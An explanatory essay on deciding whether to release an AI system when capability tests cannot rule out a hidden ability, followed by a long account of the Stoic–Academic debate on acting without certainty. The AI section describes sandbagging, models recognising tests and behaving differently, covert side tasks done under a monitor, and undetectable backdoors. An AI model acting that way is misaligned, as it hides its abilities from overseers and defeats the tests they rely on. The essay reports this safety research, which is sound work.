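# Deciding whether to release an AI system when tests cannot rule out a hidden capability

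## What capability tests show and what they leave open

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities before releasing them. In a capability test, also called a dangerous capability evaluation, the system attempts a task that stands in for something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or planning laboratory work that could lead to a weapon. If the system does well, the developer adds safeguards or holds the system back. A poor score is harder to act on, because the system may lack the ability or the test may have failed to bring it out, and the developer has to decide about release without knowing which.

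A hidden capability is something a system can do but did not do in testing, for whatever reason. A test result is clean if the capability the testers looked for did not appear. Ruling out a capability means having enough evidence to treat it as absent for the decision at hand, which requires less than proof. The practical problem is what to do with a system that has clean results when its developer still cannot rule out a hidden capability.

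### Tests, thresholds and the four options

Developers concentrate their tests on a few areas where the harm could be very large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, one of the company's language models, covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and "high-stakes misalignment", the danger that a model works against the people it is supposed to serve when much depends on it. Some tests are written questions with an answer key, which are cheap to run. Others are long assignments in which the system uses software tools. The most expensive tests are trials in which researchers give some participants access to an AI system, withhold it from others, and compare how the two groups do. The difference between the groups is the system's "uplift".

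Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on its models includes CoBench, a test relevant to automated research, which thezvi describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical review of the report. Anthropic built CoBench from technical problems it had already encountered and solved internally, and a model's score is the share of problems for which it finds the underlying cause. A model that Anthropic keeps for internal use scored 62.8%. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

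A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Thresholds are usually defined by effects in the world. Anthropic's policy, as thezvi quotes it, sets the threshold for automated research at the point where automation doubles the pace of AI progress. No test measures that directly, so somebody has to judge what a score of 62.8% on a set of old technical problems implies about the pace of progress. That judgement can be wrong even if the test was sound.

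Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows what crossing a threshold means in practice by describing two levels of protection. At the lighter level, the company trains a model to refuse harmful requests and gives outsiders a way to report weaknesses. At the heavier level, it adds programs that screen conversations as they happen, rewards for people who find ways around the screening, vetting of users who are exempt from it, and controls against theft of the model. At the time, Claude Opus 4.6 had the heavier protection, and the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4 had the lighter.

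After testing a system, a developer can release it with ordinary safeguards, restrict the release with extra safeguards or limits on users or functions, postpone the decision and test more, or withhold the system from the public. A withheld system may still run inside the company, which carries its own risks. According to thezvi, Anthropic now reviews models before wide internal use as well. Every option has drawbacks. Screening that stops a would-be poisoner also stops some legitimate biologists, and nobody benefits from the system during months of further testing.

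### Why one success settles more than many failures

A system can do a task if at least one combination of wording, tools and number of attempts gets it to succeed, so a single genuine success establishes the capability. The system lacks the capability only if every combination fails, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and a hundred failed tests cover only a hundred of them.

For language models, the number of untried cases is enormous. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* covers a related problem, the rare input on which a normally safe system does something catastrophic. Current methods for estimating such risks depend on finding those inputs, and there are so many possible inputs that a thorough search might be impractical. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard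 cryptographic assumptions, that some deliberately planted behaviours can escape even every efficient test of a certain kind.

A success is evidence of a capability only if it is genuine. A right answer to a multiple-choice question may be luck, and a model whose training data included the test questions may reproduce answers that it could not have worked out. Testers can deal with both problems by repeating the test and writing new questions. Even a genuine success proves only that the model can do the task the testers set. Leading models already do better than experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of solving problems in laboratory procedures, but these results don't show whether the models would help an untrained person do laboratory work. The most careful attempt to answer that question also shows that a test can find no sign of a dangerous capability and still leave the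 question largely open.

### Too few tasks, or the wrong ones

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience. They worked individually in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its known genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety screening switched off. Both groups had to work out for themselves what to do and which materials to ask for, and they could try as often as they liked.

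The main measure, which the researchers had fixed in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This shows no sign of uplift, but nine successes among 153 people are too few to establish whether the AI helped. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter, and also with AI more than doubling them.

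Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that the success rate for a typical task of this kind is 1.42 times as high with AI as without, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 85%. This analysis deserves less trust than one they had committed to beforehand, though some of the other results also suggest that AI helps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

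The trial's main measure, the number of people who finished the job, was a weak test of how much the models helped, because the job was so hard that hardly anyone finished it in eight weeks, with or without help. The choice of tasks and participants also limits the result. The trial covered only novices and models from mid-2025. A trained biologist might get more or less out of the same models, and newer models might help the same novices more.

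How much the trial leaves open depends on the size of effect one fears. An uplift of 1.42 times does not much worry thezvi, who is concerned about something more like a tenfold acceleration, and above all about people doing what they previously could not do at all. The trial is fairly informative about a tenfold effect, because Hong and colleagues interpret their range as probably excluding anything above 2.62 times. The same data would not clearly show whether the uplift exceeded a policy threshold of two times.

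### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a system can give on a test. Testers reword the instructions, supply tools, allow more time or more attempts, and sometimes train the system further on similar tasks. If they do little of this, a low score may reflect their limited effort more than the system's ability.

In the biology trial, the novices prompted the models themselves, with uneven success. They got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For molecular cloning, which required exact DNA sequences and reagents, they struggled to get accurate answers from the models, which were often wrong. That is appropriate for a study of what novices can achieve, because real novices would have the same trouble, but it makes the trial a poor guide to what the same models could do for someone who knows which questions to ask and can spot a bad answer.

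Developers have this problem in their own tests too. In February 2026, Anthropic reported on two tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could undermine the company's oversight of it. In one, SHADE-Arena, testers told the model to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to work only on its main task. It succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in writing under a monitor, and 16% of the time without written reasoning. Anthropic had tried some variations of the prompt but had not trained the model for the task, and it said the model might have succeeded under other circumstances. The other test, Subversion Strategy, concerned a model that misbehaves too rarely for testing to catch but would have the opportunity to misbehave in a large deployment. Anthropic judged the model "clearly under-elicited" and said it had no confidence in the value of the results.

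More effort would narrow the gap, but it is hard to know when to stop. A testing team has a few weeks and a limited budget. After release, far more people experiment with the system for as long as it stays in use, and some of them will have tools or techniques that did not exist when testing ended.

Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, argues that existing tests of covert ability deserve little trust because elicitation is weak, the models probably recognise that they are being tested, and they could plausibly underperform on purpose.

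### Sandbagging and the recognition of tests

Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test, deliberately or as a result of training. To do so deliberately, a system must be able to tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Apollo Research, which tests models for other companies, have shown leading models telling the two apart with high reliability. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic stood by its view that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe but took the model's evaluation awareness as an "urgent sign" that the company's test scenarios needed more realism.

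How a model is inclined to behave is different from what it is able to do, and most of what Anthropic wrote in February 2026 about models recognising tests concerns inclination. Anthropic said the biggest challenge for its assessments of behaviour was the possibility that a model reliably identifies test scenarios and acts differently in them. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned explicitly about whether it was in a test, and this moderately changed its behaviour, mainly its readiness to go along with harmful instructions. Anthropic tried to make its scenarios more realistic, ran most of the important tests both with and without a technique meant to suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test, and looked at data from real use. On that basis it considered the risk adequately managed for the time being.

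Anthropic was less worried about a model hiding an ability than about it hiding a disposition to sabotage. It reasoned that a model disposed to sabotage has an obvious motive to hide that disposition, while a model that is good at virology has no such clear motive to hide its skill. Anthropic saw no evidence of sandbagging that would affect its decisions under its policy. However, scores on two tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons fell slightly during training, for reasons it could not explain. It did not believe sandbagging was the cause. That may be right, but the example shows that the only visible sign of sandbagging could be a slightly lower score with several possible explanations.

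*Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, September 2026) summarises a later risk report in which the company goes further on what models may be able to do. Anthropic now thought it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and acknowledged that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. It added that a model might temporarily lower its performance on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because a person told it to or of its own accord, for instance to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. These are possibilities, not findings that any model had hidden a dangerous ability. In response, Anthropic kept working on making its tests more realistic, while maintaining arguments that do not depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring a system after deployment.

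Observers disagree about how much a model's ability to recognise tests undermines the results. Anthropic holds that it only partly undermines assessments of behaviour, while thezvi thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and a lot more if a model really were dangerously misaligned. This objection is serious because it means a test's average reliability may be the wrong measure. A test might work well on a thousand harmless models and fail on the dangerous one, since only that one has a reason to behave differently. The absence of remarks about being tested is not enough to reassure testers either. Researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog chose their main case studies from transcripts without such remarks, and still described this as "far from enough".

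*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blinded exercise that tested whether skilled auditors could catch sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability during testing. The researchers came from Anthropic, the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. One team prepared five models, some of which hid an ability on at least one test, and a second team, the auditors, had to identify which ones did. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They had missed one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagged all three that were not. In a further 80 person-hours they were free to train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly, which Taylor and colleagues describe as still worse than chance.

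Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task recovered the full hidden ability of every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that had hidden nothing, so the auditors could not tell from a higher score whether a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore treat removing sandbagging and detecting it as separate problems, and they recommend this kind of training for removal. Removal is arguably more important for a release decision, because the developer needs to know what the system could do once people use it. A score after training is a closer measure of that, whether or not the model was sandbagging before.

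There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this remedy. The practice round and the final together involved ten models and a single team of auditors, too few to estimate how often sandbagging would go undetected. The tests also had clear right answers, whereas in open-ended work sandbagging may be harder to spot and there may be no correct demonstration to train on. Taylor and colleagues also warn that hidden ability may be easier to bring out in models built for an exercise than in a model that underperforms because of goals it acquired in training. Anthropic's automated auditor, described in the February report, did somewhat better, but its results pointed to a similar difficulty. It identified seven of ten models to which researchers had given odd or undesirable behaviours. One of the three it missed was holding back on research work in a way that could pass for ordinary weakness.

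### Uncertified is not the same as unknown

A clean result can still be evidence against a capability, despite all these ways for a test to miss something, though it may be that nobody can certify a capability absent. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely the test was to bring out the capability if it had been there, which varies from test to test.

Anthropic's two tests of Claude Opus 4.6 differ in how much their results show. Subversion Strategy elicited so little of the model's capability that its result is hardly evidence. SHADE-Arena was a better test. Anthropic reasonably claimed only that it "could realistically have revealed concerning capabilities" and had not done so, not that it provided strong evidence. The biology trial made it unlikely that AI helps novices a great deal in that setting, but it could not show that AI gives them no help.

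Evidence can also come from outside the test. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong or accidentally deleted files, in work that Anthropic had trained it hard to do well. The company took these mistakes as indirect evidence that the model was not reliable enough to conceal a goal across a great many tests and monitored conversations. It concluded "with high but not perfect confidence" that it could rule out dangerous goals that the model pursued consistently, but admitted that it knew of no way to rule out rarer misbehaviour in situations it had not tested. The argument has the right form because it draws on several sources and treats none of them as proof, though one can dispute the level of confidence.

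Developers have already made release decisions on the explicit ground that they could not rule a capability out. How far a clean test result should change the estimated probability that a system has a capability can partly be calculated. Suppose one developer spends an afternoon on a handful of prompts, while another gives skilled testers two months, good tools and permission to train the system on the task. If both get clean results, neither has proof that the capability is absent, but the second has much better grounds for releasing its system. A rule that required certainty would treat the two alike.

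## Whether one can act without certainty: the Stoics and the Academic sceptics

The Stoics, followers of Zeno of Citium in Athens, thought that a wise person accepts only what is certain. For nearly two centuries the heads of a rival school, Plato's Academy, argued that nobody ever has the kind of certainty the Stoics wanted. The Stoics replied that nobody could then act, so the Academics had to explain how a person can choose anything without certainty.

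Arcesilaus turned the Academy to scepticism after taking it over around 268 BC, and Carneades, who headed it by 155 BC, strengthened its arguments. Neither left any philosophical writings. Carneades' pupil Clitomachus reportedly recorded his teaching in 400 books, none of which survives (Obdrzalek, *Living in Doubt*, 2006). Most of the evidence for what Arcesilaus and Carneades argued comes from Sextus Empiricus, a later sceptic from a rival school, and from Cicero's *Academica*, a dialogue in which Cicero defends the Academy. His opponent, Lucullus, speaks for Antiochus, who had spent years in the sceptical Academy before adopting a largely Stoic view of knowledge. Rackham's 1933 translation of the *Academica* is on the website Attalus, and Project Gutenberg has an older one by Yonge.

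### The Stoic standard

The Stoics distinguished an impression, which is how something appears to a person, from assent, the act of accepting that things are as they appear. An oar half in the water looks bent, but a person can decline to accept that it is bent.

The Stoics called the kind of impression that deserves assent cataleptic, from a Greek word for grasping. The definition Sextus gives sets three conditions: something real must cause the impression, the impression must reproduce that thing accurately, and an impression like it could not arise from what is not. Suppose a woman sees her brother across a table. Her impression meets the first condition because her brother is there and causes it, whereas a hallucination of him would not. It meets the second if it shows him as he is. The third is much harder to satisfy, because nothing else, whether a double or a dream, could have given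 her an impression just like this one. Even a perfectly accurate impression fails if a look-alike would have produced the same one.

In Cicero's account, Zeno added this last clause under questioning. Arcesilaus asked what would happen if a true impression were just like a false one. Zeno saw that nobody could grasp anything through such an impression, so he ruled it out by definition. Arcesilaus agreed with the addition, then argued that no impression meets the definition. Cicero is partly guessing at how the conversation went, but his account fits the later debate, in which the two schools shared a definition and disagreed about whether any impression meets it.

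The Stoics took from Socrates the idea that virtue is a kind of knowledge, that it is sufficient for a happy life, and that no argument can dislodge someone who has it. They therefore held that the wise man assents only to cataleptic impressions. As Thorsrud explains in *Arcesilaus and Carneades*, if he does so, everything he believes is true and each of his beliefs supports the others. The Stoics called assent to anything less opinion, and they counted it a moral as well as an intellectual failing. Lucullus defends this severity by arguing that a man who abandons one of his settled principles betrays the moral law, and that betrayals of friends and country start in the same way.

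### The indistinguishability argument

The Academics' case against the cataleptic impression is short. Cicero has Lucullus set it out before attacking it, and it runs like this:

1. Some impressions are true and others are false.
2. Nobody can grasp anything through a false impression, so no false impression is cataleptic.
3. For every true impression, there could be a false one that appears exactly the same.
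4. If two impressions do not differ in any way one could detect, it cannot be that one of them is cataleptic and the other is not.
5. Therefore no impression is cataleptic.

Everyone accepted that false impressions are not cataleptic, meaning that they cannot give certain knowledge, and that if two impressions are indistinguishable, either both are cataleptic or neither is. Epicurus denied that sense impressions are ever false, but the Stoics admitted that some are. So the sceptics' argument depends on the claim that for any true impression, there could be a false one that appears identical.

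Antiochus thought he could defeat the argument without disputing that claim. He objected that the Academics recognise a difference between true and false impressions when they say that some are false, and then go on to deny that difference. Philo of Larissa, who led the Academy after Clitomachus, reportedly found this objection the most upsetting. Cicero replies that the Academics still accept that there is truth and lack only a mark that guarantees it. His reply seems sound, because one can know that some impression is false without knowing which. If a man seems to remember both locking his door and leaving it open, one of those impressions is false, even if he cannot tell which.

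The Academics used two groups of cases to argue that true impressions could have indistinguishable false counterparts. In the first group, the impression doesn't come from anything real. The poet Ennius dreamed that Homer was present, and Hercules, in a fit of madness, shot his own children, taking them for his enemy's. In the second, the impression comes from a real object, but the wrong one. A man who sees Publius Servilius Geminus may think he sees Publius' twin, Quintus. Similarly, eggs are hard to tell apart, a single ring can stamp a hundred seals in wax, and the sculptor Lysippus could have cast a hundred identical Alexanders from the same bronze.

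The Stoics argued that dreams and delusions are weaker than waking perception, and that Ennius, on waking from his dream of Homer, claimed only that Homer had seemed to be there. Cicero replied that what a man says after waking is irrelevant, since the question is how convincing the dream was while it lasted. The Stoics also said that a wise man in a frenzy withholds assent because he knows he cannot tell his impressions apart. That protects him from error if he notices his condition, but dreamers and madmen usually do not notice theirs.

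The Stoics argued that no two things are exactly alike, whether eggs, wax seals, hairs or grains, and that training can reveal the differences. They cited a poultry keeper on Delos who could recognise his eggs. Lucullus added that painters see things in shadows that others miss, and that people who doubt what they see can change the light or their distance until they trust their eyes. Cicero was willing to grant that any two eggs differ, but he replied that a difference doesn't help an observer who can't detect it, and that if seeing correctly takes rare skill, most people don't see correctly.

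Another Academic argument is weaker. The Stoics believed that gods send some dreams. The Academics asked why a god who can make a false impression persuasive could not also make one that is very hard to distinguish from a true one, and then one that does not differ from a true one at all. The last step does not follow, because a false impression that is very hard to distinguish from a true one still differs from it.

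Whether the Stoics can answer the Academic objection depends on how one reads the clause that a cataleptic impression could not arise from what is not. The clause might concern only how the impression was formed. In that case a person may have many cataleptic impressions without being able to say which they are, and the Academics' examples of twins and dreams are irrelevant. Or it might require something that the person can notice. Thorsrud argues that the Stoics needed this stronger reading, because the sage must identify cataleptic impressions in order to assent only to them. On that reading the Academic objection stands, since nobody can count on discriminating perfectly, even though it may be possible in principle.

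As Thorsrud says, Arcesilaus' objection shows that no impression meets the Stoic definition, not that knowledge is impossible. Someone who confuses two eggs still has every reason to think that they are eggs. Cicero says that a single deceptive likeness makes everything doubtful, but this follows only if a source that can be wrong once deserves no trust at all. The objection still damaged the Stoics' position, because they claimed that the sage never errs.

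### The charge of inaction

The Stoics held that the wise man never has mere opinions. If no impression is cataleptic, any assent he gives will be an opinion, so he must assent to nothing. Arcesilaus drew that conclusion and recommended suspending judgement about everything. The Stoics answered that a man who did this could not live, a charge known as *apraxia*, or inaction. Obdrzalek, following Gisela Striker, finds two separate complaints in it.

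One Stoic complaint was that without cataleptic impressions, a person has no standard for preferring one course of action to another. Lucullus asks how a wise person can plan or carry out anything with confidence with nothing certain to go on. His best example is a good man who endures torture rather than break a promise. Lucullus questions why the man would accept such pain for a principle that, as far as he can tell, might be false.

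The other complaint is that people cannot act without assent, and it would apply even if there were a perfectly good standard. On the Stoic account, a deliberate act starts with an impression that something is worth pursuing. The person assents to the impression, the assent produces an impulse, and the impulse moves the body. In Thorsrud's example, a man who sees a hot bath gets in only if he accepts that it is something to enjoy. Lucullus thinks that if nobody assents to anything, nothing is in our power and virtue disappears too.

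The rule that the wise man has no opinions was a Stoic one, so the Academics could have said that any paralysis it caused was the Stoics' problem. Some Academics did dismiss the problem this way and told their critics to blame nature for hiding the truth. But Arcesilaus and Carneades both gave substantive answers, which many scholars take as a sign that they thought the problem was partly theirs.

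### Arcesilaus and the reasonable

Arcesilaus answered the objection about the mechanics of action by denying that action requires assent. An impression can directly produce the impulse that gets a man into the bath. This account makes action possible, but it also makes action look automatic. As Thorsrud points out, a person who only responds to impressions acts in the same kind of way as an animal, and the Stoics could fairly say that a good human life requires more.

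Arcesilaus offered a guide to action, the *eulogon* or "reasonable". In Sextus' report, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism*, he argues that someone who suspends judgement about everything will govern his choices by the reasonable. He reasons that happiness comes from wisdom, wisdom consists in right actions, and a right action is one that has a reasonable justification once performed. So a person who attends to the reasonable will act rightly and be happy.

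Arcesilaus took much of his vocabulary here from the Stoics but changed how it was used. The Stoics used "reasonable justification" to define merely appropriate actions, which ordinary people can perform, and reserved the term "right action" for what the sage does from unshakeable knowledge. Arcesilaus defined right action as action with a reasonable justification. If he was only arguing from Stoic premises, he had shown that the Stoics already had a substitute for certainty. It would be odd for him to help his opponents in this way, and the encyclopedia quotes one critic who compares it to a wrestler knocking a man down and then helping him up.

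The *eulogon* offers little practical guidance. A justification normally explains why someone decided to act, but Arcesilaus' sceptic has not decided in the Stoic sense. Perhaps he can say that the action seemed reasonable in the circumstances, but this does not show that it was right. Sextus' report also gives no method for telling, before acting, which of two courses will have the better justification.

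### Approval and the short voyage

Carneades distinguished what nobody can grasp with certainty from what is unclear. Whether the number of the stars is odd or even is unclear, because nothing favours either answer. In most practical questions, one answer appears true, though without any guarantee. Carneades called an impression that appears true *pithanon* ("persuasive", though translators often use "probable"), and he ranked such impressions by how much checking they had passed.

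Cicero illustrates the point with a wise man boarding a ship. The man does not know that he will arrive, but if he is sailing four miles to Puteoli with a reliable crew, a good helmsman and calm weather, it appears probable that he will get there safely, and he goes. Cicero argues that the Stoics also follow nothing better than probability when they sail, sow crops, marry and have children, so if uncertainty about the outcome prevented action, they could not do these things either.

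This largely answers the demand that a guide to action be certain. Lucullus objects that people who cannot tell true from false are not entitled to call one thing more like the truth than another, just as a man without eyes cannot judge by sight. He adds that the Academic admits he may be far from the truth even after the most careful inquiry, and so cannot trust himself. This second argument assumes that a guide must be infallible to be worth following, but a helmsman who sometimes loses a ship may still be by far the best person to steer.

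The comparison with blindness is more troubling. Carneades held that persuasive impressions are true for the most part, but it is unclear how he could find this out without sometimes identifying the truth. Obdrzalek, who thinks he did mean "likely to be true", concedes that this reading may commit Carneades to occasional infallible access to the truth, which is awkward for a sceptic. He could perhaps answer that the record of past voyages consists of persuasive impressions that mostly agree with one another. This agreement is a reason for confidence, though a determined doubter could still ask whether they are all wrong.

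Cicero gives a separate answer, taken from Clitomachus, to the complaint that nobody acts without assent. "The wise man withholds assent" can mean that he gives absolute assent to no impression, or that he refuses to answer yes or no to anything. Clitomachus' wise man withholds assent only in the first sense, so he can still follow persuasive impressions, say yes or no accordingly, and act. Cicero calls this positive response "approval", and it extends to the Academics' own doctrine that nothing can be grasped. If asked whether he knows this doctrine to be true, the wise man replies that it too appears probable to him, and that he claims no more for it than for his other views.

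Cicero argues that a wise person could suspend judgement on every subject, since Panaetius, a leading Stoic, did so about divination even though his teachers considered it certain. The example is weaker than Cicero supposes, because Panaetius kept many other convictions while he doubted divination. His case shows that a person can doubt any one thing, but it leaves open whether he can doubt everything at once.

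### The dispute among Carneades' successors

Carneades sometimes argued that the wise man would assent to things he had not grasped, and would therefore hold opinions. His successors disagreed about whether he meant it. Clitomachus thought he argued this only to make the Stoics choose between a wise man who does not act and one who holds opinions. According to Clitomachus, Carneades rejected all assent, and had performed an almost Herculean labour in driving it from our minds "like a fierce wild beast". Metrodorus of Stratonicea and Philo, according to Cicero, believed that Carneades was sincere. They held that nothing can be grasped, but that the wise man may hold opinions if he recognises them as opinions.

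At the end of Cicero's dialogue another speaker, Catulus, seems to adopt this milder position, but the text of the key sentence is corrupt. In the manuscripts he appears to approve of withholding assent immediately after saying that the wise man assents. Several editors have changed the text so that he rejects withholding assent, and Allen (2022), in *Radicalism and Moderation in the New Academy*, accepts such a correction. Allen also warns that two other ancient sources suggest Metrodorus held a different view, perhaps that Carneades never thought everything was beyond our grasp. Philo moved in that direction late in life, when he maintained that things can be grasped, though not by the Stoic standard.

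Cicero says that he trusts Clitomachus, and scholars disagree about what he means. Allen believes him, but argues that the two parties differed less about what people can know than about the standard for measuring it, and that Clitomachus' followers judged no fewer questions and held their views with no less conviction. Thorsrud thinks that "opinion" had two senses which nobody in the quarrel separated. It could mean rashly taking oneself to know, or making a modest judgement that one admits may be wrong. Carneades could then have sincerely allowed the wise man modest opinions while attributing rash ones to the Stoic sage only for the sake of argument. This reading makes both successors partly right, but it assumes that Cicero wrote carelessly. We probably cannot recover what Carneades himself believed. Clitomachus, who knew him into old age, admitted that he had never been able to work it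 out.

### Whether approval is assent under another name

One can ask whether Clitomachus' distinction works without knowing who held it. Approval may be ordinary belief under a more modest name. Sextus encourages this suspicion, since he often describes the Academics as "assenting" to persuasive impressions, using the word they were supposed to avoid.

Thorsrud argues that being convinced by an impression means taking it to be true or probably true. Otherwise, nobody would be surprised when a convincing impression turned out false, or have a reason to examine it further. In his examples, a man who has no idea whether a chemical will turn litmus paper red can entertain the hypothesis without finding it convincing, whereas a man who bets on a horse to win the Kentucky Derby does find his prediction convincing. The size of the bet shows how convincing he finds it.

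The voyage to Puteoli supports his argument. The traveller finds a safe arrival persuasive because the trip is short, the crew is good and the sea is calm, and each of these is a reason to think the ship will arrive. If his approval had nothing to do with what is true, the weather would be irrelevant to it. So the strictest version of the Academic position, in which the wise man acts on impressions without any view of how things are, is very hard to maintain.

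The distinction between assent and approval still holds in part. In a later paper, *Arcesilaus*, Thorsrud (2018) suggests that Arcesilaus might have accepted his own principles provisionally, as a basis for further inquiry, without believing them, much as modern philosophers separate acceptance from belief. The proposal is speculative, as he says, but it identifies what Stoic assent includes and approval leaves out. The Stoic sage regards a question as closed, and no argument is supposed to move him. The traveller who merely approves boards the same ship but remains ready to turn back if the wind changes. If the ship sinks, he was wrong to expect a safe voyage, but he never claimed to know it would be safe.

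A person can therefore act on approval instead of Stoic assent, though approval probably still counts as belief in the ordinary sense. Philo's version, in which the wise man has opinions and knows that they are opinions, describes the traveller more naturally than Clitomachus' does. Both versions answer the charge that sceptics cannot act, because acting on purpose does not require an impression that could not have been false, even if it does seem to require taking something to be so.

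A clean test result raises the same problem as the Academic sceptics' premise that a false impression can be indistinguishable from a true one. A system that lacks a capability and one that has it but does not show it may produce identical results. The cases differ in two ways. A tester can change the conditions and test again, whereas a dreamer cannot step outside his dream to check it. An AI system may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which has no parallel in the sceptics' example of eggs that look alike.

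## How much checking to demand: Carneades' three grades of impression

Cicero's Lucullus thought that persuasive impressions were too weak a guide to answer the charge of inaction. He said nothing could be more frivolous than following whatever seems true at first glance. To answer this objection, Carneades ranked persuasive impressions by the checks they had survived. He held that how much a person should check depends on the stakes and the time available. A developer with a clean test result must also decide how much checking is enough, because it can almost always run another test but has to stop at some point.

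Sextus Empiricus gives the fullest account of the ranking in the first book of *Against the Logicians* (cited as M 7). He lived some three centuries after Carneades and probably got the material second-hand. Allen (1994), in *Academic Probabilism and Stoic Epistemology*, thinks Sextus almost certainly took it from a lost work by Antiochus, the Academy's critic. Dillon (2016), in *Carneades the Socratic*, accepts that this is possible but sees no reason why Antiochus would have invented details of doctrine.

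### Two sides of an impression

Carneades assessed an impression in relation both to its object and to the person who has it. It is true if it agrees with its object and false if it does not, and it either appears true to the person or does not. In two of Dillon's examples, a piece of wax fruit gives a guest a false impression that appears true, and if a toad looks just like a stone, the thought that it is a toad is true but does not appear so.

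An impression's persuasiveness depends only on how true it appears to the person who has it. Carneades had to base his guide to action on appearances because nobody can compare an impression directly with its object, so some of the impressions his wise man follows will be false.

Carneades also set aside dim impressions. If the object is small or far away, or the perceiver's sight is weak, the impression is confused and persuades no one. A vivid impression appears true with some force. Sextus is vague about what vividness is, and it could mean only a strong push towards belief. Obdrzalek takes it to be a clearness that impressions usually have in good conditions. On her reading, vividness is an imperfect sign of good reasons for belief, such as clear air and a nearby object.

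### The three grades

At the lowest grade, an impression is persuasive but unchecked. It appears true and is vivid enough, and the perceiver goes along with it. But false things can also appear true. The Stoics gave the example "if someone has given birth to something, she is its mother," which sounds right but is false, because a hen is not the mother of the egg she lays.

Impressions in the middle grade are both persuasive and undiverted, where "undiverted" means that no other impression draws the perceiver away from them. Carneades observed that impressions are linked together like a chain. In Sextus' example, a man believes he is looking at Socrates because the colouring, size, shape, conversation and dress are all as they should be, and because Socrates is in a place where nobody is exactly like him. Similarly, doctors look at the pulse and the flush as well as hot skin before they diagnose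 a fever. An impression passes this check if all the impressions that accompany it also appear true. Sextus adds that one impression can be more undiverted than another, presumably because more of the accompanying impressions support it.

Agreement of this kind can mislead. If Socrates had a twin who borrowed his cloak, most of the accompanying impressions would agree, but a person who took the twin for Socrates would still be wrong. An impression may also be undiverted without any effort by the perceiver, as Obdrzalek points out, and Allen calls an impression "vacuously" unimpeded if nobody has looked for anything that might count against it. The absence of contrary evidence means much more after someone has searched for it. The check can even lead a person to reject a true impression, as when Menelaus refused to believe that he was looking at the real Helen.

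At the highest grade, an impression is persuasive, undiverted and thoroughly tested. The perceiver now examines each of the connected impressions and the conditions in which he received them. Sextus lists nine conditions:

- The perceiver's sight is not dulled.
- The object is not too small.
- The air is not gloomy.
- The distance is not too great.
- The interval between perceiver and object is not confused.
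- The place is not too vast.
- The time is not too short.
- The perceiver does not appear to be mad.
- The activity is not an inadmissible one.

A few of the items on the list are obscure or overlap, but the general idea is clear. In Allen's example, somebody glances down a long railway platform and gets the impression that a friend has just boarded a carriage. Nothing else he sees contradicts it, but he should still be wary, because a brief glance from far away is a poor way to recognise anyone.

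Sextus compares thorough testing with the way an assembly examines each candidate for magistrate or judge to see whether he deserves the people's trust. Tigani, in *Criterion of truth and common beliefs*, explains that the Greek verb for this scrutiny referred to a political procedure, and that men selected as judges did not take office until the assembly had approved them. An undiverted impression is like a candidate to whom nobody has objected, while a thoroughly tested impression is like one whom the assembly has questioned. The comparison also suits Carneades' purpose because such scrutiny can fail. According to Tigani, philosophers usually compared the "criterion" of truth with a ruler or a pair of scales, which settle a question without argument. Carneades chose comparisons with witnesses and candidates, about whom careful people can be mistaken.

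Dillon draws the line between the two higher grades differently. He imagines seeing Socrates come out of a Dublin pub that he does not normally visit. Dillon places good light and sound eyesight in the undiverted stage, and takes thorough testing to mean finding out why Socrates was there, in case the man is a clever impersonator. Sextus instead lists light and eyesight under thorough testing, but Dillon's example shows a weakness in that list, which covers only faults in seeing. An impersonator looks just as convincing in good light, so the right checks depend on how the error might have come about.

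Likewise, if an AI system's low score on one test agrees with its other low scores, the impression that it lacks the capability is undiverted. That impression is thoroughly tested only once someone has examined how skilled the testers were, what tools and how many attempts they allowed, and whether the system recognised the test. Anthropic's Subversion Strategy test failed this examination because its elicitation was weak.

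### Importance and time

Carneades' followers compared choosing a grade of impression to questioning witnesses. People question one witness in a small matter and several in a larger one. In a still more pressing matter, they check each witness against what the others agree on. Likewise, a merely persuasive impression is enough for minor matters, while matters of some importance call for an undiverted one. Matters that bear on happiness call for a thoroughly tested one. For a Greek philosopher, happiness meant how well a person's life goes as a whole.

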